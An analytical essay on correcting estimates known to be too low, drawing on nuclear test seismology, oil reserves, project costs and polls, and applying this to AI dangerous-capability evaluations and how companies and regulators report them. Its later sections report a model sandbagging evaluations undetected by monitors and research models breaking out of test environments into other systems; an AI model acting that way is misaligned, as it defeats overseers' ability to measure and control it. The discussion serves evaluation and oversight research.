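In 1987, the Reagan administration reported that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty's 150-kiloton limit. The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed. With a correction of 0.35 units, the estimated yields of the six largest tests in Kazakhstan from 1976 to 1986 averaged 153 kilotons, or 150 when the calculation included surface waves. With a smaller correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the limit. But random error alone would make about half of all 150-kiloton tests seem to exceed it, and the same method put about as many American tests over the limit.

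Better measurements of distant waves could reduce the random error but not the bias. Three independent methods, each accurate to within a factor of two, are accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 when combined, but only if they don't share a systematic error. To remove such an error, scientists needed to calibrate the Soviet site with an explosion whose yield they knew from another source.

The treaty provided for an exchange of such data once both countries ratified it. But the US Senate did not approve ratification, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough. This delayed the exchange until June 1988, even though the data would have made the measurements more accurate.

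Later that year, each country let the other measure one of its tests on site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the wave's speed shows how powerful the explosion was. The official results were still classified when Sykes (1991) reviewed the evidence in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, but the New York Times had reported that the Americans measured the Soviet test at 115 kilotons and the Soviets measured it at 122.

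These figures matched the bias-corrected yields that Sykes and a colleague had calculated from seismic waves. Sykes then fitted a formula without using the yields that Soviet scientists had published in 1989, and its estimates came close to those yields too. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) found a very good fit between seismic data and yields that Russia announced in the early 1990s.

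The joint experiment supported a correction about as large as the one American seismologists had worked out. It also supported the conclusion that the Soviet Union was observing the limit, though it could not rule out small violations. Sykes estimated that five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had yields of 157 to 170 kilotons, but his method wasn't accurate enough to detect an excess of 10% or less with confidence. He also found that explosions of the same yield differed in magnitude by up to 0.145 units between parts of the test site. On his formula, a difference of 0.145 changes the estimated yield by a factor of about 1.5, so one calibration explosion would not have been enough for the whole site.

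Van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty to delay further limits. Neither was neutral, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's report and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an advocacy group. The Senate finally approved the treaty in September 1990.

### Oil and gas fields

When a company discovers an oil field, nobody knows how much it will eventually produce. In *Probabilistic Method for Estimating Future Growth of Oil and Gas Reserves*, Crovelli and Schmoker define a field's estimated size as the amount already produced plus the remaining reserves. In the United States, this figure usually rises as the field gets older, a pattern geologists call reserve growth.

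Much of the growth comes from what companies count as reserves. They generally include only oil they are reasonably sure they can extract at a profit with existing methods. Soon after a discovery, they have drilled few wells and can be sure of only part of the field. Later wells may extend the field or reach new deposits, and better equipment may recover more from the known parts. An early estimate can therefore be correct by the rules for reserves and still be far below what the field will produce. According to GEO ExPro's *The Reality of Reserve Growth* (2022), between 1995 and 2003 growth in existing fields added three times as much oil to the world's conventional reserves as new discoveries did.

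The US Geological Survey (USGS) predicts this growth from past growth in fields of the same age. As *United States Geological Survey's reserve growth models and their implementation* explains, age stands in for the amount of work companies have put into developing a field. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil, gas field growth projections* describes the calculation. To estimate growth from age 19 to age 20, researchers use every field that passed from one age to the other during the years covered by their data. They may use entirely different fields for growth from age four to age five. In simplified form,

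growth factor at age 19 = total estimated size at age 20 / total estimated size at age 19

If the fields had a combined size of 2,000 million barrels at age 19 and 2,040 million at age 20, the factor is 1.02. Multiplying the yearly factors gives growth over a longer period. With factors of 1.02, 1.015 and 1.01, the expected size of a 50-million-barrel field after three years is about 52.3 million barrels. But individual fields vary so much that the method is useful mainly for large groups.

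*A new reserve growth model for United States oil and gas fields* (Verma, 2005) compares two models' predictions with actual reserve growth between 1992 and 1996. The model from the USGS's 1995 assessment predicted 39.3% too much growth for oil and 33.6% too little for gas. The new model predicted 11.9% too much for oil and 29.8% too little for gas. Verma had adopted the new model's method partly because it closely reproduced oil growth in the same five years, so the comparison is biased in the new model's favour.

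Even the older model was better than no correction, since a forecast of no growth would have been 100% too low. Its errors were also small relative to the total size of the fields. For the next five years, Verma predicted growth of 2.7% for oil and 5.4% for gas. If the oil forecast is 40% too high, the predicted total is off by less than one percentage point.

Longer forecasts are much less certain. Attanasi and Root (1994), in *The enigma of oil and gas field growth*, predicted that fields discovered before 1992 would add 23 to 32 billion barrels of oil by 2020. The higher figure assumed that a group of unusual fields would keep contributing the same share of total growth. Cook (2013), in *Reserve growth of oil and gas fields*, warned that such models may depend heavily on a few fields and assume that growth follows a field's age and continues for a long time. He recommended making more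 use of geology.

The USGS also had no growth model for the rest of the world when it prepared its 2000 global assessment, so it used the American pattern. As with using Nevada's formula in Kazakhstan, the pattern may not transfer, because other countries may define reserves differently or develop their fields at a different pace. The USGS sensibly tested the pattern on 186 giant oil fields outside the United States, but giant fields may not grow in the same way as small ones.

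### Public construction costs

Railways and hospitals usually cost more than the estimate a government had when it approved them. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Adjusted for inflation, the average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate over 70 years.

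The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought people make this kind of error because they focus on the details of their own plan. He once worked on a school textbook with a team that expected to finish in about two years. One member then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken at least seven years. The book took eight years. To correct such estimates, Kahneman and Amos Tversky had proposed in 1979 that people start with the results of similar past projects and then adjust for what is different about the new one.

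Flyvbjerg developed this into reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a group of comparable projects, lists their overruns and raises the new estimate until it would have covered a chosen share of them. In 2004, he and the consultancy COWI calculated these increases, called uplifts, for Britain's Department for Transport:

| Acceptable chance of an overrun | Uplift for roads | Uplift for railways |
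|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

If a railway is estimated to cost £100 million, a budget of £140 million has an even chance of being enough. That 40% uplift corrects for the usual error. A cautious department might budget £157 million, which adds a safety margin of £17 million.

The UK Treasury introduced its own uplifts in 2003. They came from the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald's review of 50 large public projects. The Treasury's guidance gave an upper and a lower figure for each type of project:

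| Type of project | Upper uplift on capital cost | Lower uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development | 200% | 10% |

Planners start with the upper figure and reduce it only if they have evidence that they have dealt with specific causes of overruns, such as an unclear design or a difficult site. In symbols,

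uplift = upper uplift × (1 − Σ cᵢ × mᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the share of the usual overrun that comes from cause i, and mᵢ is how far the planners have dealt with it, from zero to one. Suppose unclear designs account for 40% of overruns on non-standard buildings and the planners have fully settled the design. The uplift then falls from 51% to 30.6%, and the budget for a building estimated at £100 million falls from £151 million to £130.6 million. The guidance recommends that someone independent check the evidence for any reduction. Planners should aim for the lower uplift by the time they award the contract.

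Some of these percentages are uncertain because the 50 projects are divided among all the categories, with few in each. Applying them also assumes that planners keep making honest estimates. Flyvbjerg argues that many low estimates are deliberate, because projects that look cheap are more likely to win approval. A planner who expects a 40% uplift could reduce a £100 million estimate to £80 million, and the corrected figure would be £112 million instead of £140 million.

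The uplifts are hard to evaluate because projects change before they are finished. In 2004, consultants applied reference-class forecasting to a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had budgeted £320 million, which included a base estimate of about £255 million and a contingency. A 57% uplift on the base estimate gave £400 million. Edinburgh eventually built a different route for £776 million. The correction was in the right direction but far too small, although even an accurate 57% uplift should be too small for one railway in five. A fair test of the method would follow many projects and count how often they exceeded the corrected budget.

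### Election polls

The record of past errors is much better for polls, since every election reveals the true result. The table compares RealClearPolitics's final national averages with the popular vote in six US presidential elections. Figures are the Democratic candidate's lead in percentage points, and a positive error means the polls favoured the Democrat too much. The last column corrects each average by subtracting the previous election's error.

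| Election | Final polls | Result | Error | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | −1.5 | −2.4 | +0.9 | — |
| 2008 | +7.6 | +7.3 | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| 2012 | +0.7 | +3.9 | −3.2 | −3.5 |
| 2016 | +3.2 | +2.1 | +1.1 | +4.3 |
| 2020 | +7.2 | +4.5 | +2.7 | +1.6 |
| 2024 | +0.1 | −1.5 | +1.6 | −1.1 |

The correction improved the forecast in 2020 and 2024 but made it worse in the three elections before that. Over the five elections from 2008 to 2024, it raised the average size of the error from 1.8 to 2.2 points.

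Part of the reason is that each error combines any lasting bias with the luck of one election. Subtracting the previous error removes the lasting bias but brings in the previous election's luck. Let b be the lasting bias and σ the typical random variation between elections. If the random parts are independent, the average squared errors are

without correction: b² + σ²

after subtracting the average of n past errors: σ² + σ²/n

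The correction therefore helps only if n is greater than σ²/b². For the six elections in the table, the average error is about +0.6 and the standard deviation about 2.0. If those were the true values of b and σ, a correction would need errors from about a dozen elections, which span nearly half a century. Polling has changed too much in that time for the oldest errors to be a good guide.

Railway costs are a much better candidate for correction. In Flyvbjerg's data, the average overrun was 45% and the standard deviation was 38%. The bias is larger than the random variation, so even a correction based on one randomly chosen past railway would help on average. For roads, the average overrun was 20% and the standard deviation was 30%, so a correction would need at least three past projects before it helped on average.

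Pollsters also respond to their mistakes, which changes the bias. After 2016, the American Association for Public Opinion Research found that many state polls had interviewed too many college graduates and had not adjusted for it. Most pollsters then made this adjustment, but the errors were larger in 2020, and the association could not establish why.

British pollsters have overcorrected for a past error. In 2015, their final polls showed the two main parties level, but the Conservatives won by almost seven points. Several companies then changed their methods, for instance by assuming that fewer young people would vote. In 2017, the final polls gave the Conservatives an average lead of seven to eight points, but the party won by between two and three. ICM and ComRes, which had made large adjustments, reported leads of 12 and 10 points, while Survation reported a lead of one.

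The last three errors in the American table all favoured the Democrat, which might suggest a stable cause. Donald Trump was the Republican candidate each time, and some of his supporters may be less willing to answer polls. The midterm elections, when he was not on the ballot, fit this explanation. RealClearPolitics's final averages for the House of Representatives understated the Democrats' lead by about one point in 2018 and overstated their position by only 0.3 points in 2022. Subtracting the 2020 error would have made the 2022 forecast too favourable to Republicans by more than two points. But three presidential elections are too few to confirm the explanation, and it offers little basis for predicting errors in elections without Trump.

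### What a usable correction needs

These cases suggest that a correction is usable only if the true value eventually becomes known, the cause of error is stable, there are comparable past cases, and the correction rule is fixed in advance. AI evaluation meets some of these conditions, but mainly for narrow targets.

Correcting an estimate from past errors requires eventually learning the true values. Elections and finished projects reveal them, and the 1988 experiment came close to doing so for a Soviet test. Evaluators can find the true value by running the test if the target is narrow enough, such as the share of a given set of tasks that a model solves with 50 million tokens. They can't find it for what a well-funded attacker could achieve, because someone may always find a better method.

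A correction based on past errors is more reliable when the cause of those errors stays the same. The rock under Nevada did not change from one nuclear test to the next, whereas pollsters kept changing their methods. AI evaluation is more like polling, because the gains from larger token budgets and better scaffolds vary between models and tests. A correction based on last year's models may therefore be too small or too large.

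Correcting an estimate from past errors requires comparable past cases. Flyvbjerg had data on 58 railways, but evaluators have few planned re-tests, and the published ones may not be typical. Older models also may not be a suitable comparison for each new generation. The Nevada formula overstated the yield of the Alaskan explosion almost fourfold, which shows how large an error a poor comparison can cause.

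One condition for correcting an estimate is that the rule be fixed in advance. The Treasury published its percentages and its method for reducing them before planners applied them to new projects. The United States, by contrast, revised its seismic correction during a dispute about Soviet compliance, and every revision changed how many tests seemed to break the treaty. AI evaluators could meet this condition now by writing down, before they see a model's score, how they will calculate a correction. But a fixed rule doesn't help if there is no good evidence for the percentage it uses.

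Evaluators can sometimes calibrate on the new model instead of relying on older ones, much as the joint experiment calibrated the Soviet site. Suppose a model solves 240 of 300 tasks with a limit of ten million tokens per task, and the other 60 runs stop at the limit. The evaluator picks 20 of those runs at random and continues them to 50 million tokens, and the model solves five. That suggests it would solve about 15 of the 60 with the higher limit, which raises the estimated score from 80% to 85%. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 runs, and it corrects only for the token limit.

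## What reports and rules require now

The main rules for frontier AI don't require developers to raise a score by the points a larger token budget would probably have earned. Companies mostly allow for underestimates in other ways, such as calling a result a minimum, acting at a warning level below the one they consider dangerous, or arguing that they elicited the model's abilities well. They do this in safety frameworks, where they state in advance which abilities will trigger which safeguards, and in system cards, where they report the tests of a particular model.

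### Lower bounds and buffers in company frameworks

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI calls any one round of elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on a model's abilities in real use and misuse. To approximate what a capable attacker could achieve, it aims to test with the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI commits to accounting for the remaining uncertainty, but doesn't say how large it is or give a rule for handling it. For example, if a model scores 55% and the danger level is 60%, knowing that 55% is a minimum doesn't settle whether to act.

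Under the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold for each dangerous ability, which a model should reach before the critical level. The margin between the two is mainly meant to cover progress between rounds of tests. It also protects against an elicitation gap smaller than the margin, but the framework gives no figure for the margin or the gap.

Anthropic once published a numerical safety margin, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2023). It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better algorithms). The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the danger level. A model that fell just short of triggering the warning in one round could therefore increase its effective compute fourfold before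 the next and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level.

That factor of 1.5 left little room for poor elicitation. An elicitation gap equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the range AISI gives, could alone have used up most or all of the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic also planned to build a margin into its scoring by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. It chose this rule because it expected that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Such a model has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing under this rule, compared with 10% if it gets one try.

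In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a commitment to test models with the resources a realistic attacker would have, and to forecast informally how much the results might rise with further training and elicitation before the next round of testing. The February 2026 rewrite reorganised the policy around regular Risk Reports and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. A margin protects people only if crossing a threshold has consequences, so the loss of the pledge may matter more than the loss of the buffer.

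### What the 2026 system cards claim

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) puts the model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in the company's framework, so the classification would be the same even if OpenAI had underestimated the model's capability.

Underestimates matter much more when a company concludes that a model has not crossed a threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, Anthropic treats the model as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) but not new ones (CB-2). It reasons that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

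| Model and risk | Company's conclusion | Main support | What an underestimate could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity | Critical level reached | The model meets the definition | Nothing to the classification |
| Claude Opus 5.5, weapons | CB-1 but not CB-2 | Similarity to Mythos 5.1, shared weaknesses | Wrongly rule out CB-2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, AI research | No sustained doubling of pace caused by AI | Internal measures, consistent external tests | Hide a crossing |

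The last row leaves the least room for error. Anthropic's private estimate for its July models was just under a factor of two, so if it was even slightly too low, the true figure could be above the threshold.

Anthropic mentions a "temporarily wider safety margin" for Opus 5.5 to guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. While the margin is in place, the filters wrongly block more harmless requests. The wider margin reduces the harm an underestimated model could do, but doesn't make the capability estimate more accurate.

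### Arguments by comparison

Anthropic has compared several other models with earlier ones this year. In its May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, it concluded that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. It argued much the same for Claude Sonnet 5 in its June *System Card* (2026) and for Claude Opus 5 in its July *System Card* (2026).

A comparison has a real advantage over a single score, because an elicitation gap that affects both models equally cancels out:

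true difference = measured difference + (new model's gap − old model's gap)

Suppose the old model scores 60% and the new one 62%. If better elicitation would add 5 points to both scores, the true difference is still 2 points. If it would add 5 points to the old model's score and 12 to the new one's, the true difference is 9 points. The second case is plausible because newer models often gain more from large token budgets.

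The comparison also depends on the original assessment of the older model. If Anthropic underestimated Mythos 5.1 and wrongly placed it below CB-2, placing Opus 5.5 there because it is similar would repeat the mistake. Small steps can also add up. If each of five releases is two points better than the last, the total improvement is ten points, although no single comparison looks alarming.

GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with extra computing power to work on a problem along several lines at once. According to the blog 4o4 AI, OpenAI generally treats safety results for the ordinary version as "strong proxies" for Pro. But splitting a fixed budget among ten attempts can raise scores considerably on some tests, and Pro may use more computing power in total. In 2025, however, OpenAI tested the Pro version of GPT-5 separately on biology because the model was close to the High threshold and the extra computing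 power could raise its scores.

### Sandbagging and corrected cards

OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without monitors detecting it. OpenAI showed this mainly by instructing the model to evade the monitors, so the result doesn't show that Astra underperforms on its own. But it weakens a common argument that a low score is genuine, which is that the model's written reasoning contains no plan to fail.

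Anthropic has used a version of that argument. Mowshowitz (the blogger thezvi), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's description of a "lightweight" check in which a model read a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests, looking for sandbagging or refusals. If 0.3% of the transcripts contained sandbagging, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one case, though the model reading them would still have to recognise it. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it, but Mowshowitz doubts this will stay true as models improve.

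Companies correct their reports when they find a specific error. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the test. In June, Anthropic corrected its description of one test in the Opus 4.8 card from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". Readers of the first version would have thought the limit might have cut runs short, making the score too low. Neither correction adjusted for an expected bias.

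### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, and Meta declined.

Signatories agree to use elicitation methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. The Code's examples include changing the computing budget, scaffold and tools, fine-tuning the model, and improving prompts. The Code also says evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to find bugs or refusals that lower scores. It suggests that 20 working days or more is enough for most evaluations.

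A separate provision covers the remaining error. When signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a "safety margin" that allows for the limits of their assessments. The Code gives two examples: under-elicitation and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The second example comes close to requiring companies to learn from their past errors.

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous at 60% on some test, and better elicitation has raised its earlier models' scores by up to 12 points. The company could apply a 12-point margin by introducing stronger safeguards at 48%, and leave the reported scores unchanged. The Code doesn't prescribe this or any other method, and it sets no minimum margin. A margin must be "appropriate", so two companies with identical results could choose margins of 2 and 20 points.

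Signatories must describe their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. They have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore know how large a margin is when the public doesn't.

American rules require less detail. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments, but not to make a numerical correction. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House document. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to monitor their systems' capabilities and work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

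### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued in 2025 that companies' reports mostly failed to support their claims that their models were safe. One of his complaints was that companies published high scores without explaining why those scores didn't indicate danger. For example, OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of four biology tests and nearly reached the ceiling of the fourth. OpenAI judged that its models were only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain which results would have changed this judgment.

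His other main complaint was poor elicitation. On some of the RE-Bench research problems, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7. METR had already obtained 0.51 with Sonnet 3.6. The difference between Anthropic's and METR's scores for that model was ten times the improvement Anthropic reported from 3.6 to 3.7. Anthropic had noted that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's. Stein-Perlman accepted that there might be a good reason for this, but thought Anthropic should have given it.

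Stein-Perlman also cited Google DeepMind, which raised a score on AI research tasks from about 0.15 to 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. This is weaker evidence of an underestimate, because the recalculation changes what the score measures. The higher score applies to someone who can test the outputs and keep the best, not to someone who has to use the first. Stein-Perlman called his examples cherry-picked, since outsiders didn't have enough information for a systematic analysis. The examples show that large gaps occurred, but not that such gaps were typical.

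Part of the first complaint no longer applies. OpenAI relies on safeguards rather than arguing that Astra is too weak at hacking to be dangerous, so it has no low score to justify. Anthropic explains its CB-2 decision by citing specific weaknesses that limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce experts. This is more informative than its 2025 statement that Claude Sonnet 4 was below the "thresholds of concern", but readers also need to know how Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1.

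Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would much affect companies' decisions. OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence against this. When OpenAI decided that the model might reach the Critical level, it tightened its internal controls and paused work that did not comply with them. It acted without proof that the model had crossed the threshold, so in effect it applied a safety margin, though it did not calculate one.

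Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show that his point about outsiders still holds. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that research models broke out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 article in *Science*, Holz gives them credit for disclosing this, but points out the broader problem that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

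### Publishing curves and test conditions

McFadyen, who works at AISI, and her co-authors recommend reporting capability over a range of computing budgets instead of at a single one. They say this lets readers tell a test on which a model has almost levelled off from one whose scores are "budget-censored lower bounds". Suppose two models both score 60% with ten million tokens, but with one million the first scored 59% and the second 45%. The second is much more likely to improve with a larger budget, which readers couldn't tell from the 60% scores alone.

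They make two further recommendations:

- Evaluators should state and justify their other choices, such as how often a model may submit an answer and whether it learns if the answer is right.
- Anyone comparing generations of models should use the same protocol and the same wide range of budgets, or account for the differences.

The researchers also suggest distinguishing between gains on new tasks and greater reliability on tasks a model could already solve. A rise in score from 50% to 60% could reflect either, and an attacker who can try repeatedly benefits more from newly solvable tasks.

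A curve covers only the methods the evaluator tried. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. An evaluator who publishes a curve therefore still needs to describe how they elicited the model's capabilities.

In 2025, researchers published STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. Developers who follow it report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, and how they elicited its abilities. They also report the uncertainty in the scores and explain what results would have changed their conclusion, which is close to what Stein-Perlman asked for. STREAM is a standard for disclosure, so a developer can follow it and still publish a score that is too low, but the disclosures make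 it easier for readers to see why.

### What outside evaluators need

Several companies have promised to embed outside evaluators with access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the evaluators' results useful. For example, an evaluator who sees only transcripts the company chose can repeat the company's mistakes without noticing.

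AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, proposes that evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose their methods and the kind of access they had. It also proposes that companies should admit several organisations and let them report where they disagree with one another or with staff.

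The last two conditions would be especially useful for measuring understatement. Suppose a company reports 55% and an outside team gets 63% on the same tasks, using five times the token budget and a version of the model that doesn't refuse. If both publish their results and conditions, readers learn that the elicitation gap was at least eight percentage points, provided the outside team's successes are genuine. Readers would learn nothing about the gap if the company published only a joint statement that the model is below the threshold.

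Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders who test only the final version, shortly before release, miss risks from earlier versions that the developer already uses internally. It also cites models' awareness of being tested as a reason for deeper access. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator and would benefit from such a requirement, but its argument about timing is sound, since a test before public release can't reveal what a model could do months earlier.

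More access won't necessarily reveal a model's limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Outside evaluators also have to choose a scaffold and a budget, and may know less than the developer about how to get the most out of its model. If they get a lower score than the developer did, the developer's score may have been inflated or the evaluators' elicitation may have been worse.

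## Whether a report should change its number, and how

An evaluator who suspects that a score is too low still has to decide what to publish. For example, an invented model called Kestrel solves 56% of a set of hacking tasks with a limit of 20 million tokens per attempt. The evaluator wants to know how often a well-funded attacker would succeed with it. After allowing for errors in both directions, they estimate the attacker's success rate at 64%, with a 95% range from 56% to 73%. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that reaches 70%.

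The evaluator has at least five options:

| Option | What readers get | What they still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score with a warning | 56%, possibly too low | The size of the error |
| Curve over budgets | 45% at 2 million tokens, 53% at 10 million, 56% at 20 million | Any allowance for errors unrelated to the budget |
| Range with separate allowances | 56%, plus 3 to 21 points for errors that lower the score, minus 0 to 6 for errors that raise it | A best single figure |
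| Corrected estimate | 64% | The raw score and the reasons for the change |
| Raw score, with a margin at the threshold | 56%, and a rule that safeguards start at 55% instead of 70% | An estimate they can use for other purposes |

### Strengths and weaknesses of each option

The raw score is the easiest to check, because anyone with the same model and protocol can repeat the test. But readers can't tell from a warning that the score may be too low whether the true rate is 58% or 75%, and the developer should act only if it is 75%. Evaluators can also attach the same warning to every report, no matter how well they elicited the model's capabilities.

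A curve shows how much the budget matters without assuming anything about larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of agents that attack and defend computer systems, favours drawing the curve from existing runs because this keeps the model, tasks and runs the same.

The study also shows how such curves can mislead. DeepSeek v4 Pro's score on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, barely changed with the budget, but its runs already had a low limit, so a gain had little chance to appear. On BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a fairly low cost, and more expensive runs did not necessarily score higher. Even a steadily rising curve does not account for leaked answers, undetected cheating or untried scaffolds.

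A range can cover all these errors, and separate allowances show the direction of each. If better elicitation could add ten points and hidden cheating could remove ten, the net correction is zero, but the score is much less certain than one with no known errors. When the allowances are unequal, the range should extend further in the direction of the larger one. Reporting Kestrel's result as 56% plus or minus 17 points would include 73%, but it would also include 39% to 56%, and the evaluator thinks the attacker's rate is almost certainly not that low.

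Lowering the threshold leaves the published score unchanged and makes the caution part of the developer's policy. But a fixed margin is the same size however thorough the test was. If the evaluator had stopped Kestrel at two million tokens, the score would have been 45%, below even the lowered threshold of 55%. A developer could therefore avoid the safeguards by testing less thoroughly. To prevent this, the margin has to be larger when elicitation is weaker, so whoever sets it needs the evaluator's allowances for that test.

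A corrected estimate gives readers the single figure most of them want, but it is also the most disputed option, in AI and in other fields.

### How chemists treat results that are too low

To measure a pesticide in food, a laboratory first extracts it into a simpler solution. Some of the pesticide usually stays behind in the food, so the result is lower than the true concentration. Chemists call the share that they extract the recovery, R, and they can correct for it:

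corrected result = raw result / R

If a laboratory finds 7.0 milligrams per kilogram with a method that recovers 70%, the corrected result is 10.0.

In *Harmonised Guidelines for the Use of Recovery Information in Analytical Measurement* (1999), written for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, Thompson, Ellison and colleagues recommended that laboratories make this correction unless they have a specific reason not to. They argued that a measurement is meant to estimate the true concentration, and that results can't be compared when laboratories follow different practices. The same food could be over a legal limit in a laboratory that corrects and under it in one that doesn't.

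They also answered the objection that a correction makes a result look less certain. Suppose the instruments in the example are accurate to 3% and the laboratory knows the recovery to within 14%. The relative uncertainty of the corrected result is

√(0.03² + 0.14²) = 14%

The raw result seems almost five times as precise only because its 3% uncertainty leaves out the pesticide that the laboratory knows it missed. Thompson and colleagues concluded that a laboratory must either correct for a substantial known loss or state a much larger uncertainty.

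AOAC International, which had helped to produce the guidelines, agreed with the science but not with correction as a general policy. According to FAO, the United Nations food agency, a committee that considered the guidelines for international food standards also declined to make correction a general requirement. Some delegations objected to the cost of working out a recovery for every food and pesticide, and some said they needed comparable results more than the best estimate of the truth. But the committee still required laboratories to state whether they had corrected a result, and if so by how much and by what method, which FAO describes as "of over-riding importance".

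### Arguments about correcting an AI score

The main argument for correcting AI scores is the same as in chemistry. An evaluator who believes a figure is eight points too low for readers' purposes misleads them by publishing only that figure.

If a report leaves its figure uncorrected, readers who know about elicitation gaps will make their own adjustments. One might add 5 points to Kestrel's 56% and another might add 20, and neither has to explain why. A published correction gives everyone the same adjustment to criticise. This works only if the report also gives the raw score, because a reader who doesn't know that 64% includes a correction may add another.

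Critics can reply that evaluators don't know how large the error is. Chemists estimate recovery by adding a known amount of pesticide to a sample and measuring how much they get back. But Thompson and colleagues warn that added pesticide may come out more easily than pesticide already bound to the food, so the corrected result may still be too low. Password-locked models, the closest equivalent in AI, have a similar weakness.

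Evaluators can know something about the size of an error without knowing it exactly. The standard international guide to measurement uncertainty (JCGM, 2008) covers fixed errors that repeating a measurement can't reveal. If scientists have reason to think that such an error exists and matters, they can describe its size with a probability distribution based on that reason. The result then depends partly on judgement, so another team may reach a different one. Evaluators should therefore report the errors they measured separately from the ones they guessed, so that readers can replace the guesses with their own.

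A stronger objection is that even the direction of the correction depends on the target quantity, so Kestrel's 56% may be too low an estimate for a well-funded attacker and too high for a beginner. Chemists call a method "rational" if it is meant to measure the total amount of a substance, and "empirical" if the quantity is defined as whatever the procedure measures, which leaves nothing to correct. An AI score is empirical if its only purpose is to compare models under one protocol, but not if readers want to know what an attacker could do. A report can serve both purposes by giving the raw score for comparison and a separate correction for each target it names.

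A fixed correction can also go out of date. Suppose evaluators add six points to every score because last year's models gained six points from a larger budget. If a new model would gain 12, its corrected score is still six points too low. Chemists face this problem when they correct results for one food using a recovery rate measured in another, and the best remedy in both fields is a new measurement.

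Corrections can also change a rule by accident. Thompson and colleagues make an exception for legal limits that regulators based on uncorrected results. The same exception makes sense for AI thresholds. If a developer had based a 60% threshold on the raw scores of earlier models, the right comparison would be Kestrel's raw score of 56%. Using the corrected 64% would make the rule stricter without anyone deciding to.

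Finally, adjusted scores are harder to compare and check. Two developers could report 64% for the same model, one by adding eight points to 56% and the other by adding 19 points to 45%. The second figure depends far more on judgement, but readers can't see this without the raw scores. If the developers choose their corrections after seeing the results, critics may also suspect them of picking a convenient number, as happened with the 1990 census. These problems are a good reason not to publish a corrected score alone, but a much weaker reason to leave it out of a report that also gives the raw score and the method.

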